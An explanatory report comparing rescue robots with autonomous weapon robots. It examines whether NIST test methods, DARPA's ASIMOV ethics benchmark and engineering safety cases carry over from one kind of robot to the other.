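# Rescue Robots and Weapon Robots: Does Safety Assurance Carry Over from One to the Other?

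## What do rescue robots and weapon robots have in common?

A rescue robot is a ground, air or sea robot, with any degree of autonomy, that people use to find, reach, supply or evacuate others in danger. An autonomous weapon is a weapon system that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The broader term "weapon robot" also includes armed robots that a person operates remotely. Rescue robots and weapon robots have opposite purposes, but they can share a chassis, sensors, software and a funder.

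Engineers and regulators use performance tests, safety cases, certificates, human supervision, and sometimes ethical rules written into the software to decide whether a robot is safe enough to use. For civilian robots, these tools are mostly meant to prevent harm to people. They may not work for a machine designed to harm people, and tools developed for weapons may not be much use to rescuers. Whether the tools carry over depends a good deal on what the two kinds of robot have in common.

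### What rescue robots do

Rescue robots and weapon robots are both used mostly to observe. *Assessing the Search and Rescue Domain as an Applied and Realistic Benchmark* (Schneider and Wildermuth, 2016) describes robots that measure chemical or radiological hazards, scan half-collapsed buildings so that engineers can judge whether crews may enter, and search for survivors. After the 2011 earthquake and tsunami in Japan, robots surveyed more than 10,000 square metres of submerged ground in under 16 hours in the water and found over 100 large objects that crews had to remove. Ground robots dominated the field until about 2005, when small drones arrived. By Schneider and Wildermuth's count, the only disaster response between 2011 and 2016 that used robots but no drone was to the sinking of a South Korean ferry, where the teams needed an underwater vehicle.

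Robots are less advanced at delivery and evacuation than at search. Schneider and Wildermuth want a rescue robot to clear debris, open a closed door, bring water and basic medical supplies to a casualty, and carry a two-way audio and video link so that a responder can make a rough diagnosis. They say that robots have a long way to go in the "rescue" half of search and rescue. In their description, a robot helps get people out mainly by providing a map, which the human team uses to plan a route to the person the robot has found.

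In 2016, an operator either drove the robot directly or set a destination and left the low-level steering to an autopilot. Robots that could search an area alone and report what they found existed only as experiments. Research has since moved on to groups of drones. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo, 2026) comes from within STEADFAST, a Dutch project that develops and tests human-supervised drone swarms for both soldiers and first responders.

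Rescue robots have long had ties to the military. Most professional ground robots that rescuers deploy come from bomb disposal, which is why so many are slow tracked vehicles with an arm on the front. The robots that searched the World Trade Center rubble in September 2001 came out of a US military research programme.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The Congressional Research Service (2026), the research arm of the US Congress, notes that states have not agreed on a definition. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, and the US defence department have their own working definitions, which mostly overlap.

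The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. After a person switches it on, its sensors detect heat, shape, movement, sound or radio signals, and it fires when the readings match a "target profile", a generalised description such as the infrared signature of a type of military vehicle. The user therefore cannot know in advance who or what the weapon will strike, or exactly when and where. This is central to the ICRC's (2026) case for new treaty rules. A weapon does not need AI to meet the definition. Landmines meet it, as do the automatic guns that shoot down missiles approaching a ship. The definition excludes weapons that only steer themselves or lock on to a target someone has already picked.

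The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, counts a weapon as autonomous if, once switched on, it can choose and attack targets without further input from an operator. This includes "operator-supervised" weapons, which an operator watches and can stop from attacking. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. A particular tank formation or flotilla qualifies as a specific group, but a model of tank is too general. As the Congressional Research Service points out, these categories depend on what the operator does and very little on how sophisticated the machine is. The directive excludes mines, which the ICRC includes. It also excludes unarmed platforms, so it doesn't cover a rescue drone even if an army owns it.

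The boundary is blurry in practice. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the example of a brigade that launches a drone swarm at a particular tank formation that scouts spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. The directive doesn't specify whether the operator has still selected the targets if the swarm then hunts for the tanks one by one. According to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. The deadline passed in early September, and no new text seems to have been published by the start of December, so the 2023 wording remains the one to use.

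Most autonomous weapons in service are very different from rescue robots. The ICRC reports that militaries generally aim them at objects such as missiles, radars and warships, usually away from civilians, and that the weapons are often fixed in place with a human supervisor able to intervene. Drones that search for people to attack are less common, but the ICRC worries that militaries are moving toward them, since it sees militaries using autonomous weapons against more types of target and in more situations.

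### A search drone and an attack drone, layer by layer

The Kargu-2 is a small rotary-wing attack drone from the Turkish company STM. It has the same five layers as a commercial quadcopter that a fire service flies over rubble: movement, navigation, perception of people, decision and physical effect.

Rescue robots and weapon robots move in much the same way. Both have batteries, rotors and a flight controller. Schneider and Wildermuth require a rescue robot to move steadily enough for its sensors to work and to position itself precisely, and a designer of attack drones would require the same. However, the fire service wants its drone to return, which reduces how far it can fly.

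Rescue robots and weapon robots also navigate by similar methods. A drone finds its position by satellite when it can, and otherwise combines inertial sensors, a compass and often a laser scanner or camera to locate itself while building a map. The two kinds of robot differ in why their signals fail and what their designers expect to happen next. Concrete and steel block a rescue robot's radio, and Schneider and Wildermuth want a continuous link to the operator however autonomous the robot is, so a lost link is a fault. In war, an enemy jams the link, and some attack drones have to carry on without it. Russia's V2U, which Just Security dates to February 2025, can operate where radio control is impossible. Weapon robots also face hacking, spoofing and decoys, and the ICRC concludes that autonomous weapons are inherently less reliable in armed conflict than in peacetime conditions.

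Rescue robots and weapon robots can detect people from the same physical signals. Rescuers look for trapped casualties by sight, sound and heat, all of which are on the ICRC's list of signals that can trigger a weapon. A warm, human-shaped patch looks the same in a thermal image from either kind of drone. But a rescuer is looking for any living person, whereas an attacker who means to obey the law must also distinguish fighters from civilians, and a thermal camera doesn't measure that difference.

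Rescue robots and weapon robots differ most clearly in who decides what to do after a detection. In the more advanced modes that Schneider and Wildermuth describe, a search drone that detects someone stops and alerts its operator, or finishes its sweep and hands over a map with the positions marked. A person then decides what to do next, whereas an autonomous weapon itself acts on the detection. The Department of Defense defines target selection as identifying a target "for engagement", and that purpose is more or less the whole difference between the two kinds of robot at the decision layer.

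Sources disagree about whether the Kargu-2 has ever made that step alone. A UN panel reported in 2021 that drones of this kind had hunted retreating forces in Libya in 2020. In a passage quoted by the disarmament group Article 36, the panel says the weapons needed no data link to an operator, "in effect, a true 'fire, forget and find' capability". STM denies that the drone is fully autonomous and says a human operator carries out its strikes. The panel's wording also leaves unclear how much any single drone did by itself.

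Sometimes only a procedure separates a semi-autonomous weapon from an autonomous one. The US company Anduril's Altius drones can find and track targets and fly an entire mission by themselves, but the company's chief executive said in a 2023 interview, cited by Just Security, that an operator must approve each strike. By that account, the Altius is semi-autonomous because of how people operate it. New orders, perhaps with new settings, could make it autonomous without any change to the airframe.

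The two drones are opposites in their physical effect. The quadcopter may have no effect beyond its noise, or it may drop water or pain relief. Schneider and Wildermuth require that no part of a rescue robot endanger operators, rescuers or casualties. The Kargu-2 carries an explosive charge, and its function is to endanger someone. The directive therefore defines minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still carrying out the mission, and it expressly rules out doing so by never engaging. An attack drone can thus count as safe while hurting the people its commander intended to hurt, provided it hurts few others.

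### Two meanings of "dual use"

Righetti and Boulanin (2026), in *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?*, trace the term "dual use" to the US Office of Technology Assessment, which coined it in the 1990s for technologies that underlie weapons of mass destruction but also have peaceful purposes. In export control, it now means technology with both civilian and military uses. In wider debates about science, it means something developed for a good, or at least harmless, purpose that could also cause harm if used in ways its developers did not intend.

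People confuse these senses, but a case can fit one and not another. A robot that drags wounded soldiers to safety has a military use, but nobody has misused it. As Righetti and Boulanin say, military use isn't necessarily harmful use. A burglar who scouts houses with a thermal-imaging search drone has misused it without any military involvement. The STEADFAST project's full title names both military and first-responder operations, so its developers can hardly call the military use unintended. Longo treats dual use in that project as a design question. Data, algorithms and categories move between civil and military work, and developers who want to limit a system's purpose have to build the limit in from the start.

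### The vocabulary of assurance

Safety assurance means producing evidence and argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The AI principles in the Department of Defense directive call for testing and assurance of a capability "within those defined uses", so evidence for one use doesn't automatically count for another. Part of the evidence comes from test methods, which are published, repeatable procedures that each measure one capability of a robot, such as how steep a ramp it can climb. Test methods don't set the pass mark a robot must meet for a particular purpose.

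A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is acceptably safe in particular conditions. For the fire service's quadcopter, the top claim might be that flights over a rubble site don't expose rescuers to unacceptable risk. Smaller claims support it, for instance that a motor failure leads to a slow descent, or that crews ground the drone in high wind. Each of these rests on a test result, a calculation or a training record. If the crew hangs a heavy package from the drone, someone has to redo part of the argument.

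Certification is a formal decision by an authorised body that a system meets stated requirements. Weapons go through a similar process. The directive requires three senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding, with exceptions mainly for supervised defensive systems. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions obliges its member states to check whether they could use a new weapon lawfully. The United States never ratified the protocol, but the directive also requires a legal review.

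Oversight means that people supervise the system and can step in. Someone "in the loop" has to approve an action before it happens, while someone "on the loop" watches and can stop it. An ethical governor is a software module that compares a robot's proposed action with coded rules and can block or change it. Meaningful human control requires people to understand, decide and answer for what the system does, beyond formally approving it. Longo argues that a human in the loop isn't enough for this, because people also need to be able to contest what the system does during design, missions and review. The US standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment", has no agreed definition. Just Security reports that American diplomats called this vagueness deliberate in 2016, because the right level varies with the setting.

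### Three claims behind one word

Someone who calls rescue robots and weapon robots symmetrical could mean any of three things.

The mildest claim is that rescue robots and weapon robots share parts. Drones largely do share the parts used for movement, navigation and sensing. Righetti and Boulanin add examples from software: ROS, a toolkit that roboticists wrote for civilian work, now has a military offshoot, and open-source flight software steers many Ukrainian attack drones.

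A stronger claim is that the same assurance tools work on both. Shared parts don't establish this. Under the Department of Defense directive, an approved autonomous weapon needs a new senior review if its intended targets or missions change enough to fall outside the original approval, even if every component stays the same. The tools also don't need shared parts to carry over. For example, a lesson about how supervisors lose track of an automated system would apply whatever the machine is made of. In June 2018 the ICRC convened independent experts in autonomy, AI and robotics to examine how people keep control of civilian autonomous systems, and the ICRC (2019) concluded that this experience could inform human control over weapons.

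The most troubling claim is that the ability to help is also the ability to harm, so someone could make a helpful robot harmful by changing its goal but not its abilities. This possibility, here called reversal, probably comes in degrees. Righetti and Boulanin rate open-source drone flight software as riskier than an open-source surgical robot because, although either could hurt someone, the flight software is easier to misuse directly and could do damage on a larger scale. Reversal can also be possible where safety assurance doesn't carry over. For example, a robot that finds people might work perfectly well for an attacker even though every certificate it earned in rescue work had become worthless. Reversal can also fail on identical hardware, since a detector that only recognises people lying still under debris would be of little help to someone hunting people who run.

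Any one of these claims can be true while the others are false. Anyone can check for shared parts by taking apart a rescue drone and a weapon drone. Shared assurance and reversal are harder to settle, and the following sections test them.

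## Do tests written for one kind of robot work for the other?

Test methods are the simplest assurance tool to compare, since each measures a single capability. Two American programmes are useful to compare because they started with different kinds of robot. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, wrote tests for robots that search collapsed buildings, and bomb squads and armies later adopted the tests. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the Pentagon, is paying for an ethics benchmark for autonomous weapons and expects it to be useful to civilians too.

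### From collapsed buildings to bomb disposal

NIST develops its tests with ASTM International, which publishes voluntary technical standards. In January 2007, ASTM limited the scope of the work to urban search and rescue. According to NIST's *Ground Robot Tests*, the suite now has more than 50 methods for testing remotely operated ground, air and sea robots, with both civilian and military sponsors. Buyers have used the ground tests to specify more than $60 million worth of robots for dealing with improvised bombs, and more than 250 civilian and military bomb technicians have trained with them. Bomb-disposal teams from NATO countries also use the tests.

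NIST defines a "response robot" as a remotely deployed device that extends its operator's awareness and reach while lowering the operator's risk. The definition doesn't mention victims or rescue, so it didn't limit the tests to rescue robots. Rescuers and bomb technicians also often used much the same machines.

Every test in NIST's *Standard Test Methods For Response Robots*, a guide for buyers, has an apparatus that anyone can rebuild, a procedure, a metric and a definition of a fault. In the terrain test, the apparatus is a confined course of sand, gravel or ramps. An operator drives the robot around a figure of eight for at least 150 metres, and the metric is its average speed in metres per minute. If the robot gets stuck or its control software fails before the end, the testers log a fault. Harder versions of the course have crossing ramps or "stepfields", uneven blocks that imitate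 rubble.

The score depends on the operator as well as the robot. For the full assessments, the manufacturer supplies an expert driver, because NIST wants to record the best the robot can do. Other operators run 5- or 10-minute versions and compare their success rate with the expert's. In NIST's example grading scale, an operator is "proficient" starting at 40% of the expert's score and "expert" starting at 80%.

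Buyers choose their own minimum for each capability, and NIST's comparison software filters out robots that haven't demonstrated it. A fire chief and an army bomb squad can therefore use the same gravel results but require different speeds. This is probably the main reason the tests moved so easily from one group to the other. The minimums depend on the mission, and NIST had let users set them from the start.

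### What ten clean runs prove

A robot that succeeds ten times out of ten may still fail sometimes. Suppose it completes each repetition with probability R, independently of the others. It then completes n in a row with probability Rⁿ. To reach 80% confidence, a tester rules out every value of R that would produce n successes in a row less than 20% of the time. The lowest remaining value satisfies Rⁿ = 0.2, so the tester can claim a reliability of at least 0.2^(1/n). This is about 85% for 10 repetitions without a failure, 92% for 20 and 95% for 30.

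NIST's usual objective is 80% reliability with 80% confidence. Eight runs without a failure would meet it, so ten are slightly more than enough. NIST extends a trial to 20 or 30 repetitions depending on the number of failures. By the same reasoning, it could tolerate one failure in 20 repetitions or three in 30.

Those limits keep the confidence figure from being too high, even though extending a test after a failure gives the robot another chance to pass. A robot whose true reliability is exactly 80% would pass at 10, 20 or 30 repetitions about 19.5% of the time in total, just under the 20% that the confidence level allows.

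An 80% reliable robot fails one time in five. That may be tolerable for a machine that carries a camera into a basement, since the crew can back it out and try again. NIST lets the sponsors of a test set stricter thresholds for missions where fewer failures are acceptable. The formula works equally well for a weapon, but high reliability takes many more trials to demonstrate. If an army wants evidence that an attack drone holds its fire when a civilian is in view, it needs 161 trials without a failure to claim 99% reliability at 80% confidence, and 1,609 to claim 99.9%.

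Making those trials resemble combat would be a bigger problem than running enough of them. NIST's tests "are not intended to surprise anybody", and NIST wants operators to practise them. That makes sense for obstacles like gravel, which behave the same way however much the driver has practised. But an enemy who finds a decoy that fools a drone will use it again, so the drone's failures are not independent, and its record on a familiar course is a poor guide to its performance in combat. A weapon tester could keep NIST's arithmetic but would have to add trials in which someone tries to make the robot fail.

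### A good score in Dallas

NIST's *Introduction to Ground Robot Test Methods* (2022) describes a drone test that costs about $100 to build. Four stands in a line hold buckets with a ring inside each, some pointing straight up and others tilted at 45 degrees. The pilot flies set paths past the buckets, and the drone is lined up correctly when its camera shows a complete ring. The smallest version fits on an indoor basketball court.

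The emergencies that NIST lists for the test include searching a collapsed structure and delivering flotation devices to a flooded house, but also a hostage situation on a bus and a "suspicious vehicle takedown". For all of them, the pilot performs the same task in the test lane, bringing a camera to the right place at the right angle.

A robot's purpose can change greatly while its task stays the same, as happened in Dallas. On 7 July 2016 a gunman killed five police officers there and then took cover in a college building. When negotiations failed, police fixed about a pound of plastic explosive to the arm of a bomb-disposal robot, drove the robot close to the man and detonated the charge, killing him. This was apparently the first time police in the United States had killed someone with a robot. Officers controlled the robot throughout, so it was a weapon robot but not an autonomous weapon.

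The Dallas police needed the robot to drive through a building with a load and position it accurately. Bomb technicians need robots that can do this because they often place a small charge next to a suspected bomb to break it apart. NIST measures driving and handling, among other skills, so a good score would have correctly predicted that the robot could do what the police wanted. In that narrow sense, the tests carry over to weapons.

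But the score would not have helped anyone decide whether the police should do it, or whether the robot was acceptably safe for that use. Those decisions depended partly on what the blast would do to anyone in the next room, and whether the charge could go off early with officers beside it. A test score is only part of the evidence for a particular use. Someone has to supply the rest of the evidence and the argument, and in Dallas the police were doing so in the middle of an emergency.

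The tests also assume that a remote pilot stays in control of everything the drone does, although NIST allows some autonomous behaviour. An army could therefore use the suite to compare how well its attack drones fly and see, but not to learn how they choose what to attack, which is what DARPA wants to measure.

### DARPA's benchmark for weapons

In its January 2024 announcement, *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program*, DARPA asks contractors for a quantitative benchmark of how ethically difficult a situation is and how ready an autonomous system is to act in it. The announcement excludes any work on weapons or their algorithms. DARPA has in mind "autonomy readiness levels", modelled on the technology readiness levels that engineers have used since the 1970s to rate how mature a technology is.

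DARPA explains its terms with an analogy to the US electrical code. The whole code is a *standard*, and the sections that apply to factories are a *reference*. An *instance* is a specific safety problem in a factory, and an *approach* is one electrician's way of dealing with it. In ASIMOV, the reference covers autonomous weapons, and DARPA left the full standard for others to write. An instance might be an aerial search for a radar vehicle parked near civilians, and an approach is one piece of software that has to carry it out.

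To build a reference, contractors begin with the US defence department's five principles for AI (responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable). They break each principle down into behaviours and then into "observables", which a computer can record during a test. Some observables are visible from outside, such as where the drone went. Others are intermediate steps in the software's reasoning, such as whether it considered a no-strike list. DARPA wants "test ports" that expose those steps, so the maker has to open up the software at least partly. NIST, however, can test a robot without knowing anything about its code.

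DARPA needs the inside view because it wants to score ethical performance separately from technical performance. A drone that attacks a bus may have mistaken it for an army truck, which is a failure of vision. But if the drone recognised the bus and attacked anyway, the fault is in its reasoning, which better cameras won't fix.

The benchmark has its own targets to meet:

| Measure | What it means | DARPA's example | Target |
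|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Share of situations that the benchmark can score | 800 out of 1,000 is 80% | 80% in phase one, 95% in phase two |
| Repeatability | How often near-identical situations get the same score | 30 out of 50 is 60% | 68%, then 95% |
| Compactness | How far contractors can cut the inputs and keep 90% of phase-one coverage, at phase-two repeatability | 100 inputs cut to 40 is 2.5 | Not yet set |

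These requirements are sensible for a measuring instrument, but a benchmark could meet them and still measure the wrong thing. For example, a benchmark that gave full marks to every drone that waited two seconds before firing would cover nearly every situation and give consistent results. DARPA's definitions refer to "correct" scores, but a score can only be correct if there is an agreed right answer, which is hard to find in ethics. An advisory group on ethical, legal and social questions is supposed to review the results from a human point of view. DARPA set no numerical target for that review, although it seems the most important check.

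### What ASIMOV had produced by late 2026

DARPA (2024) named seven contractors that December: the University of New South Wales, the research arm of the defence company RTX, and five companies, including Lockheed Martin and the software firm Kitware. The programme manager, T. J. Klausutis, said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible".

DARPA planned two 12-month phases, the second optional. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy* (2024) dates CoVar's $8 million contract to October 2024, so both phases would have run until roughly the end of 2026. In January 2026 the programme's page, DARPA's *ASIMOV*, still listed aims but no results. DARPA doesn't seem to have announced since then whether the second phase went ahead.

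Some of the contractors' work is public. CoVar (2026) describes GEARS, software from the programme that lets users design a scenario and evaluate its dilemmas. CoVar is now bringing GEARS into another DARPA project, on how individual decision-makers' traits affect their decisions.

*REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026) describes the fullest public example, a benchmark tried out on a simulated military drone. The researchers credit DARPA without naming ASIMOV, but their work is almost certainly part of it. Several of them work at Kitware, which says it won a $3.9 million ASIMOV contract (Kitware, 2024), and they use DARPA's readiness levels, principles, observables and test ports.

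A tester describes a scenario in ordinary English. A language model turns the description into settings for a simulator, and other software generates thousands of variations. The drone's software then flies the mission in the simulator while the benchmark logs what the software detects and decides. The tester can also replace the drone's vision with perfect information about its surroundings, so any remaining mistakes must come from its reasoning.

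Diller and colleagues give each observable a difficulty between 0 and 100. For spotting vehicles, difficulty rises with rain, fog, altitude and time away from midday. They rate each condition and use the lowest rating, reasoning that a successful run certifies the drone only up to the easiest condition it faced. High altitude with moderate fog and very light rain therefore counts as easy. A drone that passes gets the difficulty as its score, adjusted slightly for how well it did. A separate "confidence" figure is the share of checks it passed.

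The score and the confidence percentage are misleading unless read together. In the researchers' worked example, a drone passes three checks in its first run and scores 30, the difficulty of the easiest. In the second run it fails the easiest check. That check drops out of the calculation, so the score rises to 50. The average score over the two runs is 40, with 83% confidence. Because failing a check raised the score, a buyer who looked only at the score would prefer the worse record.

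For the trial, the researchers wrote a simple search program for a quadcopter that looks for military targets such as a mobile radar. They ran it in 215 configurations, varying the direction of approach, how well the surroundings concealed objects, and how many civilians were nearby and how close they were. The drone was good at classifying civilians and enemies and usually completed its mission. But it often marked targets that had bystanders near them, even in the easy configurations. Diller and colleagues conclude that nobody should deploy the drone where civilians are likely to be present.

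A capability test would have missed this, because the drone could see the civilians and would have scored high on a NIST-style vision test. So the ethics benchmark adds something that rescue tests lack. The evidence is thin, though, because it comes from one simple program in one simulator. It suggests that the benchmark can catch a gross failure, but doesn't show whether it could rank two competent systems. The researchers also admit that a simulation can't establish whether a physical kill switch works, which would take hardware tests closer to NIST's.

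### Are weapons the hardest case?

DARPA chose lethal autonomous weapons because it regards them as "the most stressing ethical autonomy use-case" and therefore the hardest possible test of a benchmark. This implies that a benchmark that works for weapons should work for any other use, including civilian ones.

DARPA argues that weapons operate among enemies, with little information and under very strict rules, whereas the makers of self-driving cars and language models have plenty of data and fairly controlled conditions. The contrast is weaker with rescue robots, which DARPA doesn't discuss. A drone over an earthquake zone also has little information, because the maps no longer match the buildings and dust obscures the view. But it doesn't face an opponent who is trying to deceive it, and its job isn't to kill, so weapons are probably the hardest case in those two respects.

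That isn't enough to make them the highest bar. Difficulty would also have to lie on a single scale, so that anything that passed the hardest test could pass all the others. Even driving difficulty doesn't lie on a single scale. Some robots in NIST's terrain charts skipped particular courses, and NIST offers its comparison software because buyers have to trade one capability against another. Ethics is unlikely to be simpler, and DARPA itself wants a separate level for each of its five principles instead of a single score.

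Weapon robots and rescue robots should also act differently when they are unsure. A weapon can usually hold its fire, and DARPA's sample observables include the ability to disengage and to move on to another target. The Pentagon doesn't consider a weapon safe just because it never attacks, but in a single doubtful case, holding fire is normally the better choice. A rescue robot that moves on when in doubt may leave someone to die. A drone could score very well on a weapons benchmark partly because it gives up readily, but that behavior would make it a bad rescuer.

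For a separate DARPA programme on difficult decisions, Kitware brought in a partner to recruit military medics and trauma surgeons, whose judgements would guide the algorithms. Deciding which of two badly injured people to treat first involves no enemy and no weapon, yet DARPA thought it hard enough to research separately. A system trained on the rules for attacking a radar truck would have learned very little about how to make that decision.

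### What a rescue service could reuse

DARPA expects ASIMOV's quantitative approach to have a broader impact among people who work on autonomy, and Diller and colleagues describe their framework as portable to other fields. The tools are portable, since a fire service could use the same simulator, scenario-generation method and logging to find out whether its search drone fails at seeing or at reasoning.

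The observables are a different matter. Some of those on DARPA's sample list would work unchanged for a rescue drone, and others would have to change their meaning or go:

| DARPA's observable | For an attack drone | For a search drone |
|---|---|---|
| Object detection, weather, line of sight | Can it find the target? | Can it find the casualty? The test is much the same |
| Chain of evidence | Why did it attack? | Why did it report an area as clear? |
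| Keep-out zones | Where it must not go | Much the same, for example near a rescue helicopter |
| Collateral damage estimate | Expected harm to civilians | Risk that it falls on someone or disturbs loose rubble |
| Proximity of people | A reason to hold back | Often a reason to look more closely |
| No-strike list, proportional force | Legal limits on the attack | No real counterpart |

The rows that carry over best are mostly technical. Fog makes both casualties and trucks harder to spot, so *REBAR*'s difficulty scale for detecting vehicles could be used for rescue with modest changes. The check that produced the benchmark's most interesting result would not suit rescue. The military drone failed that check because it marked targets near bystanders. A search drone should mark people whether or not others are near them, and the "bystanders" may be casualties too, so a fire service that used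 the benchmark unchanged would penalise its drone for correct behaviour.

A military method for weighting ethical considerations could also go wrong in rescue. In *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (2025), Akay, Tolley and Abbass of the University of New South Wales, an ASIMOV contractor, propose that a simulator weigh these considerations automatically across large numbers of scenarios. They assume that good measures for each consideration already exist, and they give more weight to considerations that vary more. If casualties are high in every scenario, they reason, casualties should carry less weight because they don't help to distinguish one option from another.

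This makes some sense for a commander comparing plans, since a loss that is the same under every plan can't help decide between them. But after an earthquake, casualties may be high under every plan, and rescuers are there to reduce them. A small difference between plans could mean many lives. Akay and colleagues include two safeguards. The decision-maker approves the measures and their ranges beforehand, so that the ranges reflect each measure's importance, and a human commander makes the final choice. A rescue service that adopted the method would depend heavily on both.

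ASIMOV's emphasis on the commander's intent carries over to rescue robots better than one might expect. Commander's intent is the goal behind the detailed orders, and knowing it lets subordinates adapt when the plan breaks down. Fire services have incident commanders too, and need robots that can adapt in the same way. But a casualty's claim to help doesn't come from the commander. A drone that passes an injured person on the way to its assigned sector should report them, even though the plan never mentioned that street. A benchmark that measured only how well a robot follows the plan would miss this, and adding only the laws of war wouldn't help, because they have little to do with a flood.

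DARPA narrowed the values further by restricting the work to doctrine, the laws of war, rules of engagement and ethical standards that someone can list. The political theorist Elke Schwarz objects to this kind of narrowing in military AI generally. In *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI* (2026), she argues that attention to legal compliance crowds out wider moral responsibility, and that a lawful act may still be unethical. She writes about weapons, but her point also applies to rescue. A fire service cares whether a robot frightens a trapped child or films the injured longer than necessary, and a list of observables drawn from the laws of war would include neither.

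Civilian robotics may be a better source for some of what is missing. Google DeepMind has an unrelated benchmark, also called ASIMOV. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) describes one part of it, which poses ethical dilemmas in text, some of them taken from science fiction. The second version is more practical. According to *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing deployed robots, it tests whether AI models recognise a risk of injury, notice danger developing in a video and respect the force and reach limits of a particular robot body. When the models had to consider a robot's limits, physics and images together, every leading model tested broke the constraints at least 30% of the time. Those models, which included GPT-5, date from 2025, and newer ones may well do better.

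For a robot that has to free someone's arm from under a beam, a limit on force is more relevant than anything on DARPA's list. Schneider and Wildermuth's requirement that no part of a rescue robot endanger a casualty could become a set of observables like this one. The accuracy of the robot's map could also become an observable, since crews may not go back to a room that the robot has wrongly reported as empty.

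In DARPA's vocabulary, rescue needs its own reference. Adding an earthquake as another instance under the weapons reference would change the setting but keep the wrong values. Diller and colleagues, whose own breakdown has 135 observables, warn that breaking principles down into observables is very labour-intensive and takes people who know both robotics and the field in question. Rescuers could build on NIST's existing workshops, which break missions down into tasks that NIST can test. Those workshops have concentrated on robots' capabilities, but the responders who attend could also say how a robot ought to behave.

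## Can a safety case or certificate be reused for a weapon?

Test results like NIST's and DARPA's can serve as evidence in a safety case. Suppose a fire service has written a safety case for a quadcopter that searches flooded streets, and an authority has approved it. An army now wants to buy the same quadcopter, hang an explosive charge under it, and reuse as much of the paperwork as it can.

### A safety case for a flood drone

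The numbers here are made up, but the structure is typical. The top claim is that flying the drone over a flooded district exposes nobody to unacceptable risk, provided the wind stays below 10 metres per second and the drone has a satellite signal. "Nobody" includes people who might be harmed because rescuers trusted the drone's search. Four smaller claims support the top one.

The drone has to stay in its search area, away from the helicopters lifting people off roofs. The evidence comes from test flights towards a virtual fence. If the drone flies at 15 metres per second, stops within 2 seconds and measures its position to within 5 metres, a margin of 35 metres is enough.

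The drone also has to fail safely. Suppose it crashes once every 1,000 flight hours, injures anyone within a 10-square-metre area, and flies over 200 people per square kilometre. The average crash then injures 0.002 people, which comes to two injuries per million flight hours. Drone operators often assess risk with a coarser method, the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), which comes from an international group of aviation regulators. Operators grade each flight by the risk to people below and to other aircraft, and the grade determines how much evidence they have to produce.

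The drone has to detect people well enough for crews to decide where to send boats. The fire service can test this by placing volunteers and dummies in the water and counting how many the drone finds. Since the detector learned from examples, the argument has to cover its training too. The University of York publishes guidance for this, called AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems). Engineers who follow it start from what the detector must do within the wider system, then argue that the requirements, data, trained model and tests are good enough.

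Finally, the operator must be able to stop the drone. The fire service measures the delay between command and response, and checks that the drone flies home if it loses the radio link.

### The same drone with a charge under it

The army needs a different top claim. A reasonable version would be that, in the stated conditions, the drone attacks only what its commander intends and may lawfully attack, and exposes nobody else to unacceptable risk. Some of the old evidence still supports this:

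| Smaller claim | Evidence that stands | Evidence the army must redo |
|---|---|---|
| Stays in its area | How the software responds to the fence | Stopping distance with the extra weight; navigation when an enemy interferes with the satellite signal |
| Fails safely | Failure rates of motors and batteries, if the load is within their limits | Harm per crash, now that the charge might go off |
| Detects people well enough | How well the camera works in rain or poor light | The detector's training, tests and pass marks |
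| Operator can stop it | Response time on a clear radio channel | Behaviour under jamming; the last moment at which an abort still works |

The evidence for the claim about failing safely is still valid, but it is no longer sufficient. The motors are no more likely to fail than before. But suppose the charge can injure anyone within 20 metres. If it went off in every crash, the average crash would injure about 0.25 people, about 125 times as many as before. If a safety mechanism stopped it from going off in 99% of crashes, the average would drop to about 0.0045, still more than double the flood drone's. The army can therefore keep the motor data, but its conclusion about failing safely now depends mostly on a mechanism that the fire service never had to test.

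The safety evidence for the detector is the least reusable, because finding a person and finding a lawful target are different problems. A detector that is good at one may make serious errors at the other.

The army also needs claims that have no equivalent in the flood case. It has to show that the charge won't arm itself while soldiers are handling it, that the blast won't reach much further than the commander expects, and that a charge which fails to explode won't injure whoever finds it later. Someone might also steal the drone or take control of it. A hijacked flood drone would be a nuisance and probably a danger to helicopters, but whoever hijacked an attack drone could use its explosive charge. In Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense requires protection against tampering and cyberattack in proportion to the damage an intruder could do with the weapon.

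### Whose harm counts

An army with enough money and test ranges could do all of that work. The main difficulty is inferring the top claim from the smaller ones.

In the flood drone's safety case, every smaller claim rules out a way for the drone to hurt someone, so together they support the claim that it is unlikely to hurt anyone. This reasoning doesn't work for the attack drone, because the precise flying, reliable detection and prompt response to the operator's commands that make the flood drone safer also make the attack drone better at killing. For the attack drone, they are evidence of safety only for people the army doesn't mean to hurt.

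This is because civil safety engineers treat harm to people as the hazard, and try to remove it or make it very unlikely. A weapon is meant to cause harm, so its maker can treat only unintended harm as the hazard. Under MIL-STD-882E, the US military's general standard for system safety, engineers list the hazards, rank the possible mishaps by severity and probability, and reduce the worst risks first, but a death counts as a mishap only if it is unintentional. If a missile kills the crew loading it, that is a mishap, but killing the enemy crew it was fired at is not.

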